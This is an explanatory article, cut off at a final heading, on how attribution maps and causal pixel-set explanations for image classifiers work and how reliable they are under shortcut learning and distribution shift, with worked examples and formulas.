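# Causal explanations and attribution maps for image classifiers, and how both behave under distribution shift

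## What question does each kind of explanation answer?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "cow", "camel" and "boat". The class with the highest score is the prediction. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, and training on labelled pictures sets their millions of internal numbers. No programmer writes a rule for what a cow looks like, so nobody can read the code to find out why a picture got its scores.

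Two families of methods explain an image classifier's prediction after it is made. An *attribution map*, often called a saliency map, scores each pixel or region by how much it mattered to the prediction, and is usually shown as a heat map over the image. A *causal explanation* shows what happens to the prediction when pixels, an object in the scene or part of the network is changed. The two can conflict for the same prediction, and how useful either is when images differ from those in training is a separate question.

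### One picture of a cow

At a common input size of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, a photograph of a cow on grass is a list of 150,528 numbers. The classifier is a function $f$ from such lists to class scores. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) defines a predictor as any function from inputs to predicted labels. This definition is useful because it refers only to inputs and outputs, not to farms or animals.

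*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports the labels that ClarifAI, a commercial labelling service, returned for photographs of cows. For one in an Alpine pasture, it returned "cow", "pasture" and "grass", each with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For a third photograph, also taken by the water, it returned "mammal" with a confidence of 0.96 but not "cow".

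An attribution map for the pasture picture might glow on the cow's head and, more faintly, on the grass around its hooves. The reader gets a ranking: these pixels mattered more than those. What "mattered" means depends on the recipe behind the map. A causal explanation of the same prediction is a statement like this one, with invented numbers: replace the grass by sand and the cow score drops from 0.99 to 0.40; replace the cow by more grass and the score only drops to 0.80. Anyone with a copy of the classifier can check that by doing it. The catch is that somebody has to choose the *masking value*, meaning whatever goes in place of the hidden pixels, and sand, flat grey and blur may well give different results. (The border between the two families is also leaky. Some attribution methods cover one patch at a time and record the drop in the score, which is already a crude experiment.)

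### Why changing differs from watching

An *intervention* means setting part of a system to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally determine it, and observing the result. Parafita and Vitrià (2019), in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, borrow an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A floor is slippery when wet, and either rain or the neighbours' sprinkler can wet it. The season affects both the rain and the sprinkler, which the neighbours run only in the dry months.

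If you see a sprinkler running, you can infer that it is probably the dry season, so it probably hasn't rained. If you switch the sprinkler on yourself, you learn nothing about the rain, because you determined the sprinkler's state and the season did not. The notation for switching it on yourself is do(sprinkler = on). In a causal diagram, this action deletes the arrow from the season to the sprinkler and leaves every other arrow in place.

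A *counterfactual* question starts from a case that occurred. For example, it is summer, it has not rained, the sprinkler was on and the floor was slippery. Would the floor have been slippery with the sprinkler off? To answer, we keep what we know from the case about the circumstances (no rain), apply do(sprinkler = off), and work out the rest. The floor would have been dry, so it would not have been slippery. Causal explanations of a single picture often answer a question of this form, about what the classifier would have output if one thing in the picture had been different.

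Someone who runs ten thousand holiday photographs through a classifier will find that green pictures tend to get high cow scores. This would happen whether the classifier uses the grass or only the cow, because the cows in holiday photographs stand on grass. To distinguish the two cases, one can change the ground under the cow and see whether the score changes.

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, did this swap on a large scale. They cut objects out of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, filled in the holes and pasted the objects onto other backgrounds. With the object removed, six representative models still picked its class 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing. With the natural background removed, accuracy fell by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points. Across 35 models, accuracy also fell by about 9 to 19 points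 as the pasted background went from closely related to the object to very remote from it. This last decline was smooth partly because they measured remoteness using classifiers' own internal representation of the classes. Distances based on word meanings gave different curves.

Some models rely less on the background. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* describes a 2025 test of a seal detector in which experimenters pasted each of 44 seals into 15 new settings, including offices and cityscapes. The detector missed the seal in only 42 of the 660 composites (6.4%), most often on beaches. Whether a particular model uses the background therefore has to be tested on that model.

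### What causes the output, and what causes the label

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) distinguishes "Why did the system deny me credit?", which is a question about a program, from "Why am I not credit-worthy?", which is about a person's finances. With an image classifier, we can likewise ask what in the image causes the model to output "cow", or what in the world causes "cow" to be the label. The meadow may cause the model's output, but the animal causes the label, which would still be "cow" if the animal were in a car park.

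A small numerical example from Arjovsky makes the gap exact. Draw a random number $X_1$. Let $Y = X_1 + \text{noise}$ and $X_2 = \beta Y + \text{noise}$, with $X_1$ and both noise terms standard normal. So $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$, and $X_2$ is an effect of it. The task is to predict $Y$ from the other two. When $\beta = 10$, $X_2$ is an almost clean copy of $10Y$, and the best predictor works out as

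$$f(X_1, X_2) = \frac{X_1 + 10\,X_2}{101}.$$

If we intervene on this predictor's inputs, raising $X_2$ by one moves the output ten times as far as raising $X_1$ by one, so a correct causal explanation of the predictor ranks $X_2$ far above $X_1$. Yet raising $X_2$ in the world does nothing to $Y$. If $\beta$ later changes to −200, a value Arjovsky considers, the predictor returns about −20 times the right number, even though the explanation of it was correct. Among linear predictors, only $f = X_1$ keeps its expected error bounded whatever $\beta$ becomes, and Arjovsky calls that one the causal explanation *of $Y$*.

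Grass corresponds to $X_2$. A correct causal explanation of a classifier that relies on grass will include grass, but the explanation does not make the classifier more robust. The word "causal" can mislead readers, because it suggests that the method finds the features that truly identify a cow.

A variable can also matter less to the model than it does in the world. In *FADO*, Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) consider a chain in which one variable causes a second and the second causes the outcome. A predictor with access to both can ignore the first variable, which then has low importance to the model even though changing it in the world would change the outcome a great deal. *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) traces a similar confusion to the word "counterfactual", which concerns a real outcome in causal inference and a predicted one in work on explaining AI.

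Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper strongly critical of most of this research, argue that by default these methods explain "the model, not the world". They add that causal methods do not fix this, because a causal claim needs assumptions about hidden common causes and usually an experiment. This objection is strong against claims about the world but much weaker against claims about the model, since anyone can set a classifier's inputs at will and run it again, which nobody can do with a patient or an economy. It is still difficult to change one meaningful property and nothing else. In Parafita and Vitrià's example, adding a beard to a photographed face raises the question of which other features should change with it.

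### Confounders and shortcuts

A case from medicine shows most clearly why a classifier might use grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to tell the hospitals apart, for instance by a metal token that one hospital placed on its scans, and this helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others.

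The hospital here is a *confounder*, a common cause of a feature (the token) and the label (through the local rate of pneumonia). It makes the two correlated although neither causes the other. In the sprinkler example, the season is the confounder. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) also requires a confounder to be unobserved.

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The term describes how useful a feature is for prediction, whereas "confounder" describes how the data came about. Geirhos and his co-authors illustrated shortcuts with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the shapes were moved, because it had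 learned to classify by location. Location and shape predicted the label equally well in the training pictures, so the pictures could not show that shape was the intended rule.

*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formally defines shortcut learning for a different kind of predictor, but the definition is general enough to cover image classifiers. It divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but in deployment it carries no such information. A predictor has learned a shortcut if it relies on the spurious part.

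By that definition, whether grass is a shortcut depends on where the classifier is used. On a farm where the cows never leave the meadow, grass is just a cue. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) gives examples where the background is needed, such as identifying a particular dog by the owners standing next to it, and others where it misleads, such as a cheetah in South African snow that could be mistaken for a snow leopard. An explanation that includes background therefore does not prove that the classifier is faulty.

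*Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared photographs in which an object appears with its usual companions (a skateboard with a person) and with unusual ones (a skateboard with a cat). Models from five families, including ones that learn from huge collections of captioned images, scored between 5.4 and 11.0 points lower on the unusual photographs. Larger models narrowed the gap but did not close it, and more pretraining data did not narrow it.

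### Three ways the test pictures can differ

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the training and test distributions of images and labels. For the cow classifier, it can take at least three forms.

The images may change while their content stays the same, for example when the farmer buys a new camera, the lens fogs up, or night falls. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the textbook definition of this *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of inputs $P(X)$ changes but $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of each label given an image, does not.

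The link between background and label can also change. On the new farm, the cows graze on a beach and the camels stand on a lawn. Cows and grass look the same as before, and only the pairing of animal and background is new. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) calls this *correlation shift* and describes the usual way to study it, which is to build a training set with a strong tie between the label and some side feature and a test set that breaks the tie. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes a well-known natural case, a collection of celebrity portraits with very few blond men. Models trained on it to recognise blond hair typically learn to use the person's gender.

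A shift can also introduce new classes. If an image shows a yak and "yak" is not one of the classifier's labels, some other class still gets the highest score. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls this *semantic shift*. Terminology varies in this literature, and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* uses "semantic shift" for a changed relation between input and label, which is closer to the beach farm example than to the yak.

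The function $f$ stays fixed in all three cases, but each affects explanations differently. On the beach farm, the parts of each picture are familiar, so an effect of grass measured in training may well still hold even as accuracy collapses. With a fogged lens, the inputs are of a kind that training never constrained $f$ on, so grass may not have the same effect. For the yak, an explanation can at best account for a prediction that could not have been right.

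Real shifts mix these forms. Beery and her co-authors used images from camera traps (fixed cameras that animals trigger) at 20 locations in the American Southwest. The classifier's error was 19.06% at locations it had trained on and 41.04% at new ones, even though both had the same species in a similar overall mix. Training and testing on crops around the animal lowered the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error still more than doubled at new locations. Cropping removes most of the background but leaves the changes in camera, lighting and angle.

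### What "more reliable" could mean

"More reliable" can mean different things when people compare kinds of explanation. Often they mean *faithfulness*, which is how well an explanation matches what the model's output depends on. Faithfulness concerns only the model, so if a classifier relies on grass to recognize cows, an attribution map that highlights the cow is unfaithful, even if it looks sensible.

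*Stability* is how little an explanation changes when the image, the data or the model changes. Afroogh and colleagues cite evidence that a single method can give inconsistent explanations for similar inputs with identical predictions. But stability alone proves little. Clark and colleagues trained cat-and-dog classifiers with a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on no images. In all three cases, five attribution methods marked the watermark strongly in test images, much as a simple edge detector did without access to the model. Such maps are very stable under retraining because they depend little on what the model learned. And if a model's behaviour changes sharply between two similar images, a faithful explanation has to change too.

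Others want to know in advance whether a classifier will fail. Such a warning would have been useful for the classifier from the first version. Its AUROC (the probability that it ranks a random dog picture above a random cat picture in "dogness") was 0.92 while the watermark was correlated with dogs, and 0.79 once it no longer was. Attribution maps highlighted the watermark for this model, but they also highlighted it for the harmless models, so the highlighting was not a reliable warning.

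A faithful explanation can also be a poor warning of errors under distribution shift. Clark and colleagues describe *suppressors*, features with no relation to the label that a good model uses to remove noise from other features. A watermark across a dog's face can be a suppressor, since a model may need to detect the watermark in order to discount it. A faithful explanation would include the watermark, and a reader could easily mistake it for a shortcut. Even where grass is a true cause of the output, the number of errors depends on which backgrounds cows appear against in new images, and no experiment on the model can reveal that.

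Last, an explanation may not help the person who reads it. People's trust in an explanation is a poor guide to whether it is useful. Afroogh and colleagues cite a study in which participants trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones. They also describe a radiologist who has found a lesion on a mammogram and must decide whether to order a biopsy. A high-quality attribution map highlights the lesion the radiologist has already found, so it may not help with that decision.

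## How are attribution maps made, and what can they fail to show?

Methods for making attribution maps differ in how much access to the classifier they need. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM compute derivatives, so they need access to its internals. LIME, Shapley-value methods and RISE only need to run the classifier many times on altered copies of the image.

### Gradients at one point and along a path

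For an image $x$ and a class score $f(x)$, the gradient map gives pixel $i$ the value $\partial f / \partial x_i$, the rate at which the class score changes as that pixel changes. One forward and one backward pass through the network compute all 150,528 values. Each value is the change in the class score divided by the change in the pixel, in the limit as the pixel change shrinks to zero, so the map describes $f$ only very close to $x$.

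Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how this goes wrong with a function of one variable,

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ therefore equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from there on. Suppose an image has a single pixel $x$. Raising the pixel from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, so the pixel matters, but the gradient at 2 is 0 because the curve is flat there. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the pixel value, but the result is still 0, as *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) points out.

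Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, collects gradients on the way to the image as well as at the image itself. The user picks a baseline $x'$, which is a masking value filled in over the whole picture (often black). The method then fades from the baseline to the photograph in a straight line, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance each pixel has travelled:

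$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the one-pixel example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so its average is 1/2. The pixel's value changes by 2, so the attribution is $2 \times 1/2 = 1$, which is exactly how much the output rose. These match because Integrated Gradients is *complete*, meaning that the scores of all pixels add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps replaces the integral.

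The method assumes that the baseline adequately represents an absence of content. Because of the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, a pixel that equals its baseline value always scores zero. With a black baseline, the black patches of a Friesian cow score zero, however much the classifier relies on them.

### Grad-CAM

A convolutional network slides small learned filters across the image. Each filter in a layer produces a *feature map*, a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responded at each place. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) use the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer because, they argue, these respond to things like object parts and still preserve the parts' locations.

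The first step gives each feature map a weight for the class $c$, by averaging the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over all $Z$ cells of the grid. The second step adds up the feature maps using those weights and sets negative totals to zero:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

Software then stretches the result over the photograph. In two of the networks tested with Grad-CAM, the grid was 14 by 14, so on a 224-pixel image each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. Grad-CAM might show that the cow's head mattered, but it is unlikely to show which part of the ear did. It takes little compute, needing only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, but the network must have convolutional layers. It assumes that one weight per filter is enough for the whole image, and that a cell deep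 in the network still corresponds to the matching place in the photograph.

### Hiding parts of the image

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) replaces the classifier, near one image, by a simple linear model. The usual version for images cuts the photograph into patches of similar colour, hides random selections of them and records the class score each time. It then fits weights such that

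$$f \approx w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i ,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if patch $i$ is visible and 0 if not. Altered images that resemble the original count for more in the fit, and $w_i$ becomes the score of patch $i$. The assumption is that patches contribute separately and their contributions add up. If the cow's head alone is enough for "cow", and so is its body alone, a sum of separate weights can't express that.

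Shapley-value methods, of which SHAP is the best known, borrow a rule for dividing costs among the participants in a project. Start from the baseline and reveal the features one after another in some order, noting how much the output changes as each appears. A feature's score is its average change over all $n!$ orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(P_i(\pi)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(P_i(\pi)\big)\Big].$$

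Here $P_i(\pi)$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are visible. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and Sundararajan and colleagues note that even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Software for images therefore hides pixels in groups and computes only an approximation.

The phrase "only the features in $S$ are visible" can be interpreted in more than one way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, distinguishes an interventional reading from a conditional one. The interventional reading fills the hidden pixels from a reference, whatever the visible ones show. The conditional reading averages over images that could contain the visible pixels, so if a cow's head is visible, the hidden pixels are likely to show a cow's body. The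 two readings give the same results only if the features are independent, which neighbouring pixels are not. In the sprinkler example, the conditional reading corresponds to seeing the sprinkler run and the interventional reading to switching it on. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites work showing that the conditional reading can give large scores to completely irrelevant features.

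RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) covers the image with many random masks. A pixel's score is the average class score over those masks that leave it visible. If $m_k$ is the $k$-th of $N$ masks and each pixel is visible with probability $p$, then

$$S_i \approx \frac{1}{Np}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(x \odot m_k)\, m_{k,i},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. RISE needs nothing but the class score. It does assume that enough masks will even out the luck of what else happened to be visible.

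LIME, RISE and interventional Shapley methods all set pixels to chosen values and run the classifier again. Sarpong and Commey classify most attribution methods as associational and argue that they become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. That is right for claims about cows and meadows, but for claims about the classifier, hiding a patch is as much an intervention as switching on the sprinkler. Attribution maps and causal explanations differ in degree, and much of the difference is that these methods average the results of many interventions into one number per pixel or patch, so the individual results can't be recovered.

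With so many choices involved, the maps are unlikely to agree. The same survey reports that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

### Does the map depend on what the network learned?

An edge detector traces the outlines in a picture without using a classifier, yet its output can look like an attribution map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noted this similarity and proposed two tests of whether an attribution method reveals more about a classifier than an edge detector does.

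The weight test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the layer nearest the output and working back until no learned weights remain. After each step, it compares a new map with the original. The test was run on Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing.

Randomising the network's layers changed gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps, but not maps from Guided Backpropagation, however much of the network was random. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, which gives cleaner-looking pictures. In maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input, the outline of a bird was still recognisable after several blocks of layers had become random, but the correlation between the old and new signed scores fell to zero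 almost at once. Both methods multiply by pixel values or by differences between them, so the input image remains visible in the map.

For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such networks do no better than chance on new images. Gradient maps again changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The Guided Backpropagation map still gave positive scores to most of the digit. In the Integrated Gradients map, many scores changed sign but the shape of the digit remained, and an analyst judging by eye could mistake the map for a legitimate explanation.

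Passing such a test tells us less about a method than failing it does. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to a newer kind of network, finds low similarity between the maps before and after the weights are changed, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". That conclusion is too strong, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would also pass.

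### The reply: maybe there was only one thing to highlight

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that even a failed sanity check can mislead. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A network with random weights also responds to the strokes, so its map may highlight the digit too. The maps then match because the image contains only one object, and the match isn't evidence for or against the method.

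They put this in causal terms. The weight test is an experiment in which the intervention is to swap the network and the outcome is the map. But the task, say digit recognition, determines both what the trained network learned and which images the experimenter tests it on. That makes the task a confounder. Their remedy is to compare the maps separately for each task and then average. With $M_t$ for a network trained on task $t$, $M'$ for a random network and $S(x; M)$ for the map of image $x$, the effect of the network on the map is

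$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x).$$

The original test corresponds to using only natural tasks. Yona and Greenfeld added artificial ones in which the right answer does not fill the picture:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell halved digits from whole ones. On whole digits, its Guided Backpropagation maps now differed clearly from those of a random network.
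- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. Both reached 99% accuracy, and each network's maps marked the object it needed.
- They pasted together pairs of ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only one of the two determined the label. The trained network was right about 77% of the time. In their example, its map marked only the espresso, and the random network's map marked both.

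The evidence consists of example maps for the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation, and covers only the weight test. These examples are enough to refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation maps never depend on the network. They are less useful for debugging a classifier with ordinary photographs of single objects, because the maps for a trained and an untrained network may still look the same on such photographs. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the weight test, when done carefully, may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

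### Shifting the numbers without changing the prediction

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, left the predictions alone and changed how the pictures were encoded. They trained a network on MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, then built a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel. The weights stayed the same. Only the constant $b$ in each first-layer unit had to change, from $b$ to $b - w^{\top}m$, where $w$ holds the unit's weights and $m$ is the shift. Then

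$$w^{\top}(x + m) + (b - w^{\top}m) = w^{\top}x + b,$$

so everything after that point is identical. Both networks scored 98.3%.

Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks. Gradient-times-input gave different maps because it multiplies the gradient by the shifted input values. Integrated Gradients gave identical maps when the baseline was a black image, but different maps when the baseline was all zeros.

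The zero baseline fails because 0 means black in the original encoding and white in the shifted one, so the two maps compare the digit with different things. According to *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), attributions should stay the same if input, baseline and model all shift together, and the formula for Integrated Gradients guarantees this. The black baseline met this condition because it shifted with the data, unlike the zero baseline. But Kindermans and colleagues then shifted the data by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant. A uniform black image no longer corresponded to the original black baseline, and the checkerboard appeared in the map of a digit with every baseline they tried for Integrated Gradients. The user could in principle recover the old map by shifting the baseline by the same checkerboard. Nobody can therefore interpret such a map without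 knowing the baseline and how the software prepared the image.

Guided Backpropagation passes this test easily but did worst in the 2018 weight test, so a good result on one of these tests does not predict a good result on another.

### Asking about a different class

An explanation of "cow" should differ from an explanation of "camel" for the same photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues count it as a strength of Grad-CAM that its maps differ by class. In their picture of a cat and a dog, the map for each class marks only that animal.

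*CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) tested the property on a larger scale. It applied five methods of the Grad-CAM family to four convolutional networks, using the correctly classified images from a sample of 1,000 validation images per network. For each image, it compared a map for the network's top class with one for its second choice, and measured what share of the top 5% of pixels the two maps had in common. Unrelated maps would share about 5% of those pixels by chance. A method passed on a network under a lenient criterion, which required a statistical test to show that the median overlap was below 50%.

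On ImageNet, 10 of the 20 combinations of method and network failed. Grad-CAM failed on three of the four networks. In nine of the ten failures the reported p-value was 1, which means most of the overlaps were above half. All five methods passed on DenseNet-201, but four of them failed when the experimenters took the maps from a normalisation layer slightly nearer the output. The choice of layer can therefore determine whether a map distinguishes between classes.

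The test by Williamson and colleagues supports the claim that maps for different classes often overlap heavily, which is weaker than their description of the maps as "nearly identical." Correct maps can also overlap, for a reason much like the one-object problem in the weight test. A typical ImageNet photograph shows one main object, and the top two classes may well be two breeds of dog. The evidence for both breeds is on the dog, so both maps should mark the dog. In the picture of the cat and the dog, by contrast, each class had its own animal. Still, two maps that coincide do little to explain why a classifier chose one breed over the other.

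To show what distinguishes the chosen class, their own method, CASE, removes from that class's gradient whatever it shares with the average gradient of the three classes the network most often confuses with it. The resulting maps passed on all four networks, but they were not clearly better than older methods' maps at locating what the prediction depends on. On the network VGG-19, hiding the 5% of pixels that CASE ranked highest lowered the network's confidence by 0.132, compared with 0.154 for LayerCAM and 0.147 for Score-CAM, two of the older methods. The classifier may depend on features that two breeds share, even though those features don't help tell the breeds apart.

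### What a score does not say about changing a pixel

A pixel's score can differ from the amount by which the output would change if the pixel changed. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two methods using an example that shows this. Let the output be $\min(x_1, x_2)$, and let the image have two pixels with values 1 and 3, each with a baseline of 0. The output is then 1. Integrated Gradients gives the pixel of value 1 a score of 1 and the pixel of value 3 a score of 0, while the Shapley method gives each pixel 1/2. Setting either pixel to 0 would lower the output by 1.

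Now do the experiment. Set either pixel to 0 and the output drops by 1, so on the tempting reading both scores should be 1. Lower the brighter pixel a little, from 3 to 2.9, and nothing happens, so half a point looks wrong as well. Both methods divide a total of 1 between the pixels, and a share of a total is a different quantity from the effect of a change. (Grad-CAM scores don't even have units that would allow such a reading, and they apply to a whole cell of the grid.)

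Could a cleverer reading of the scores recover the effect? Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for an important group of methods it can't. The idea is visible with one pixel of value 2 and a baseline of 0. Consider three classifiers:

| Classifier | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Effect of raising the pixel slightly from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ | 0 | 1 | none |
| $x/2$ | 0 | 1 | output rises |
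| $2x$ up to $x = 1$, then $3 - x$ | 0 | 1 | output falls |

Any complete method must give the pixel a score of 1 in every row, because the score must equal $f(2) - f(0)$. This score is correct by definition, but it can't be used to predict which way the output will move.

The theorem concerns methods that are complete and also *linear*. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both conditions. Fix an image, a pixel and a range of values around the pixel's current one, and suppose that:

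- the baseline puts some weight on values of the pixel outside that range, as a black image normally does;
- the class of possible models is rich enough to contain models that behave in any chosen way inside the range and are piecewise linear outside it. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this condition.

Pick any two behaviours for the model inside the range, such as "rises" and "falls" along two given curves. A user sees only the attribution scores and has to decide which behaviour the model has. Let specificity be the probability of correctly answering "rises", in the worst case over all models that rise in this way, and let sensitivity be the same for "falls". Then, whatever rule the user applies to the scores,

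$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss meets the bound exactly. The proof generalises the table by showing that, for any attribution score and any local behaviour, the model class contains a model with both.

The theorem applies only to attribution methods that meet its two demands. It covers Integrated Gradients, which meets both, but not plain gradients, which are not complete. This is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary, in which no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable demands at once.

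The result is also about the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues offer some evidence that attributions do no better on the networks that training produces. For very simple models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and under a mild condition on the baseline, they prove that a complete and linear score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of three image collections and tested whether attributions could predict if changing a sampled pixel would raise the output, and if the output would respond strongly at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing, and on images so did plain gradients and LIME. However, the experiment varied one pixel at a time, and few people read a heat map pixel by pixel, so it provides little evidence about whether a bright region marks something the classifier uses.

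The theorem leaves room for tests aimed at one specific question. If the question is about a small enough change, the plain gradient answers it, and for differentiable models the same authors prove that it can separate a clear response from a much weaker one without error. For larger changes one can simply run the classifier. To find out whether the output depends on a pixel, set the pixel to $n$ random values within a range of width $\delta$, and report a dependence if the output moves. Provided that the output never changes faster than $L$ per unit, they give a test of this kind that raises no false alarms and detects a change of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

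$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n .$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each run has a 40% chance of detecting the dependence, and five runs detect it 92% of the time. Detection takes many more runs when pixels can act together. For a watermark of ten pixels, achieving better than 90% sensitivity takes an estimated 20,000 runs, and this count grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

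Treating a group of pixels as a single unit reduces the number of scores needed. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even on extremely simple functions when one group of features is correlated. It also proves a positive result for group scores.

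## When is a set of pixels the cause of a prediction?

Another way to judge a group of pixels, besides using scores, is to leave the group visible, hide the rest of the photograph and check whether the prediction stays the same. If it does, and no smaller part of the group would preserve the prediction, the group is a *minimal sufficient pixel set*. Hana Chockler of King's College London and her co-authors treat such sets as causal explanations. Their definitions come from a theory of causation that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed for single events, such as a forest burning down or a bottle breaking.

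### Causes that have a backup

The simplest test of causation is the *but-for* test: X caused Y if Y would not have happened but for X. The test fails when a backup cause would have produced Y anyway. Chockler and Halpern's *Explaining Image Classifiers* uses a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, so her throw fails the but-for test even though it broke the bottle.

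Halpern's version of the definition fixes this by allowing some facts to stay as they were. A fact, or a set of facts, is an *actual cause* of an outcome under three conditions:

- The facts and the outcome both occurred.
- Changing those facts prevents the outcome, possibly while other variables keep the values they actually had.
- No smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

Billy's rock never hit the bottle. Keep that fact fixed, take away Suzy's throw, and the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause.

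Parts of a photograph can be redundant in much the same way. If a classifier can recognise a bus from either its rear wheel or its front, hiding only one of them does not change the prediction.

### The classifier as a causal model with two layers

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to a photograph $x$ by turning the classifier into a simple two-layer causal model. The input layer has one variable per pixel, which is "on" if the pixel keeps its original value and "off" if it takes the masking value. The output layer has a single variable, which is 1 if the masked photograph gets the same class as the original and 0 otherwise. The whole network is represented as a single step between the two layers, so the method needs no access to gradients or weights.

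Write $x_S$ for the photograph with only the pixels in $S$ visible, and $N(\cdot)$ for the predicted class. Then $S$ explains the prediction if it is sufficient and minimal:

$$N(x_S) = N(x), \qquad\text{and}\qquad N(x_T) \neq N(x)\ \text{ for every } T \subsetneq S .$$

Chockler et al. prove that, if the fully masked image gets a different class from the original, $S$ is an explanation exactly when "the pixels in $S$ are off" is an actual cause of the masked image's class. The causal claim therefore starts from a blank image and concerns the pixels missing from it. Starting from the photograph and asking what made the classifier label it a bus leads to different sets (the necessary sets, described below).

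Chockler and Halpern's more general definition is also more demanding, because it depends on whether the pixels would keep the class across a whole collection of images. For a cat's head, that means pasting the head onto many other pictures and counting how often the classifier outputs "cat". A small head might produce "cat" only on its original picture. The 2026 definition uses a single, blank background instead. The 2026 paper considers requiring the pixels to be sufficient whatever the other pixels show, but rejects this because Anchors, an earlier method along those lines, gives much less intuitive results on images. That is a weak reason if the aim is faithfulness, since a classifier may well work in an unintuitive way.

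### Do pixels cause one another?

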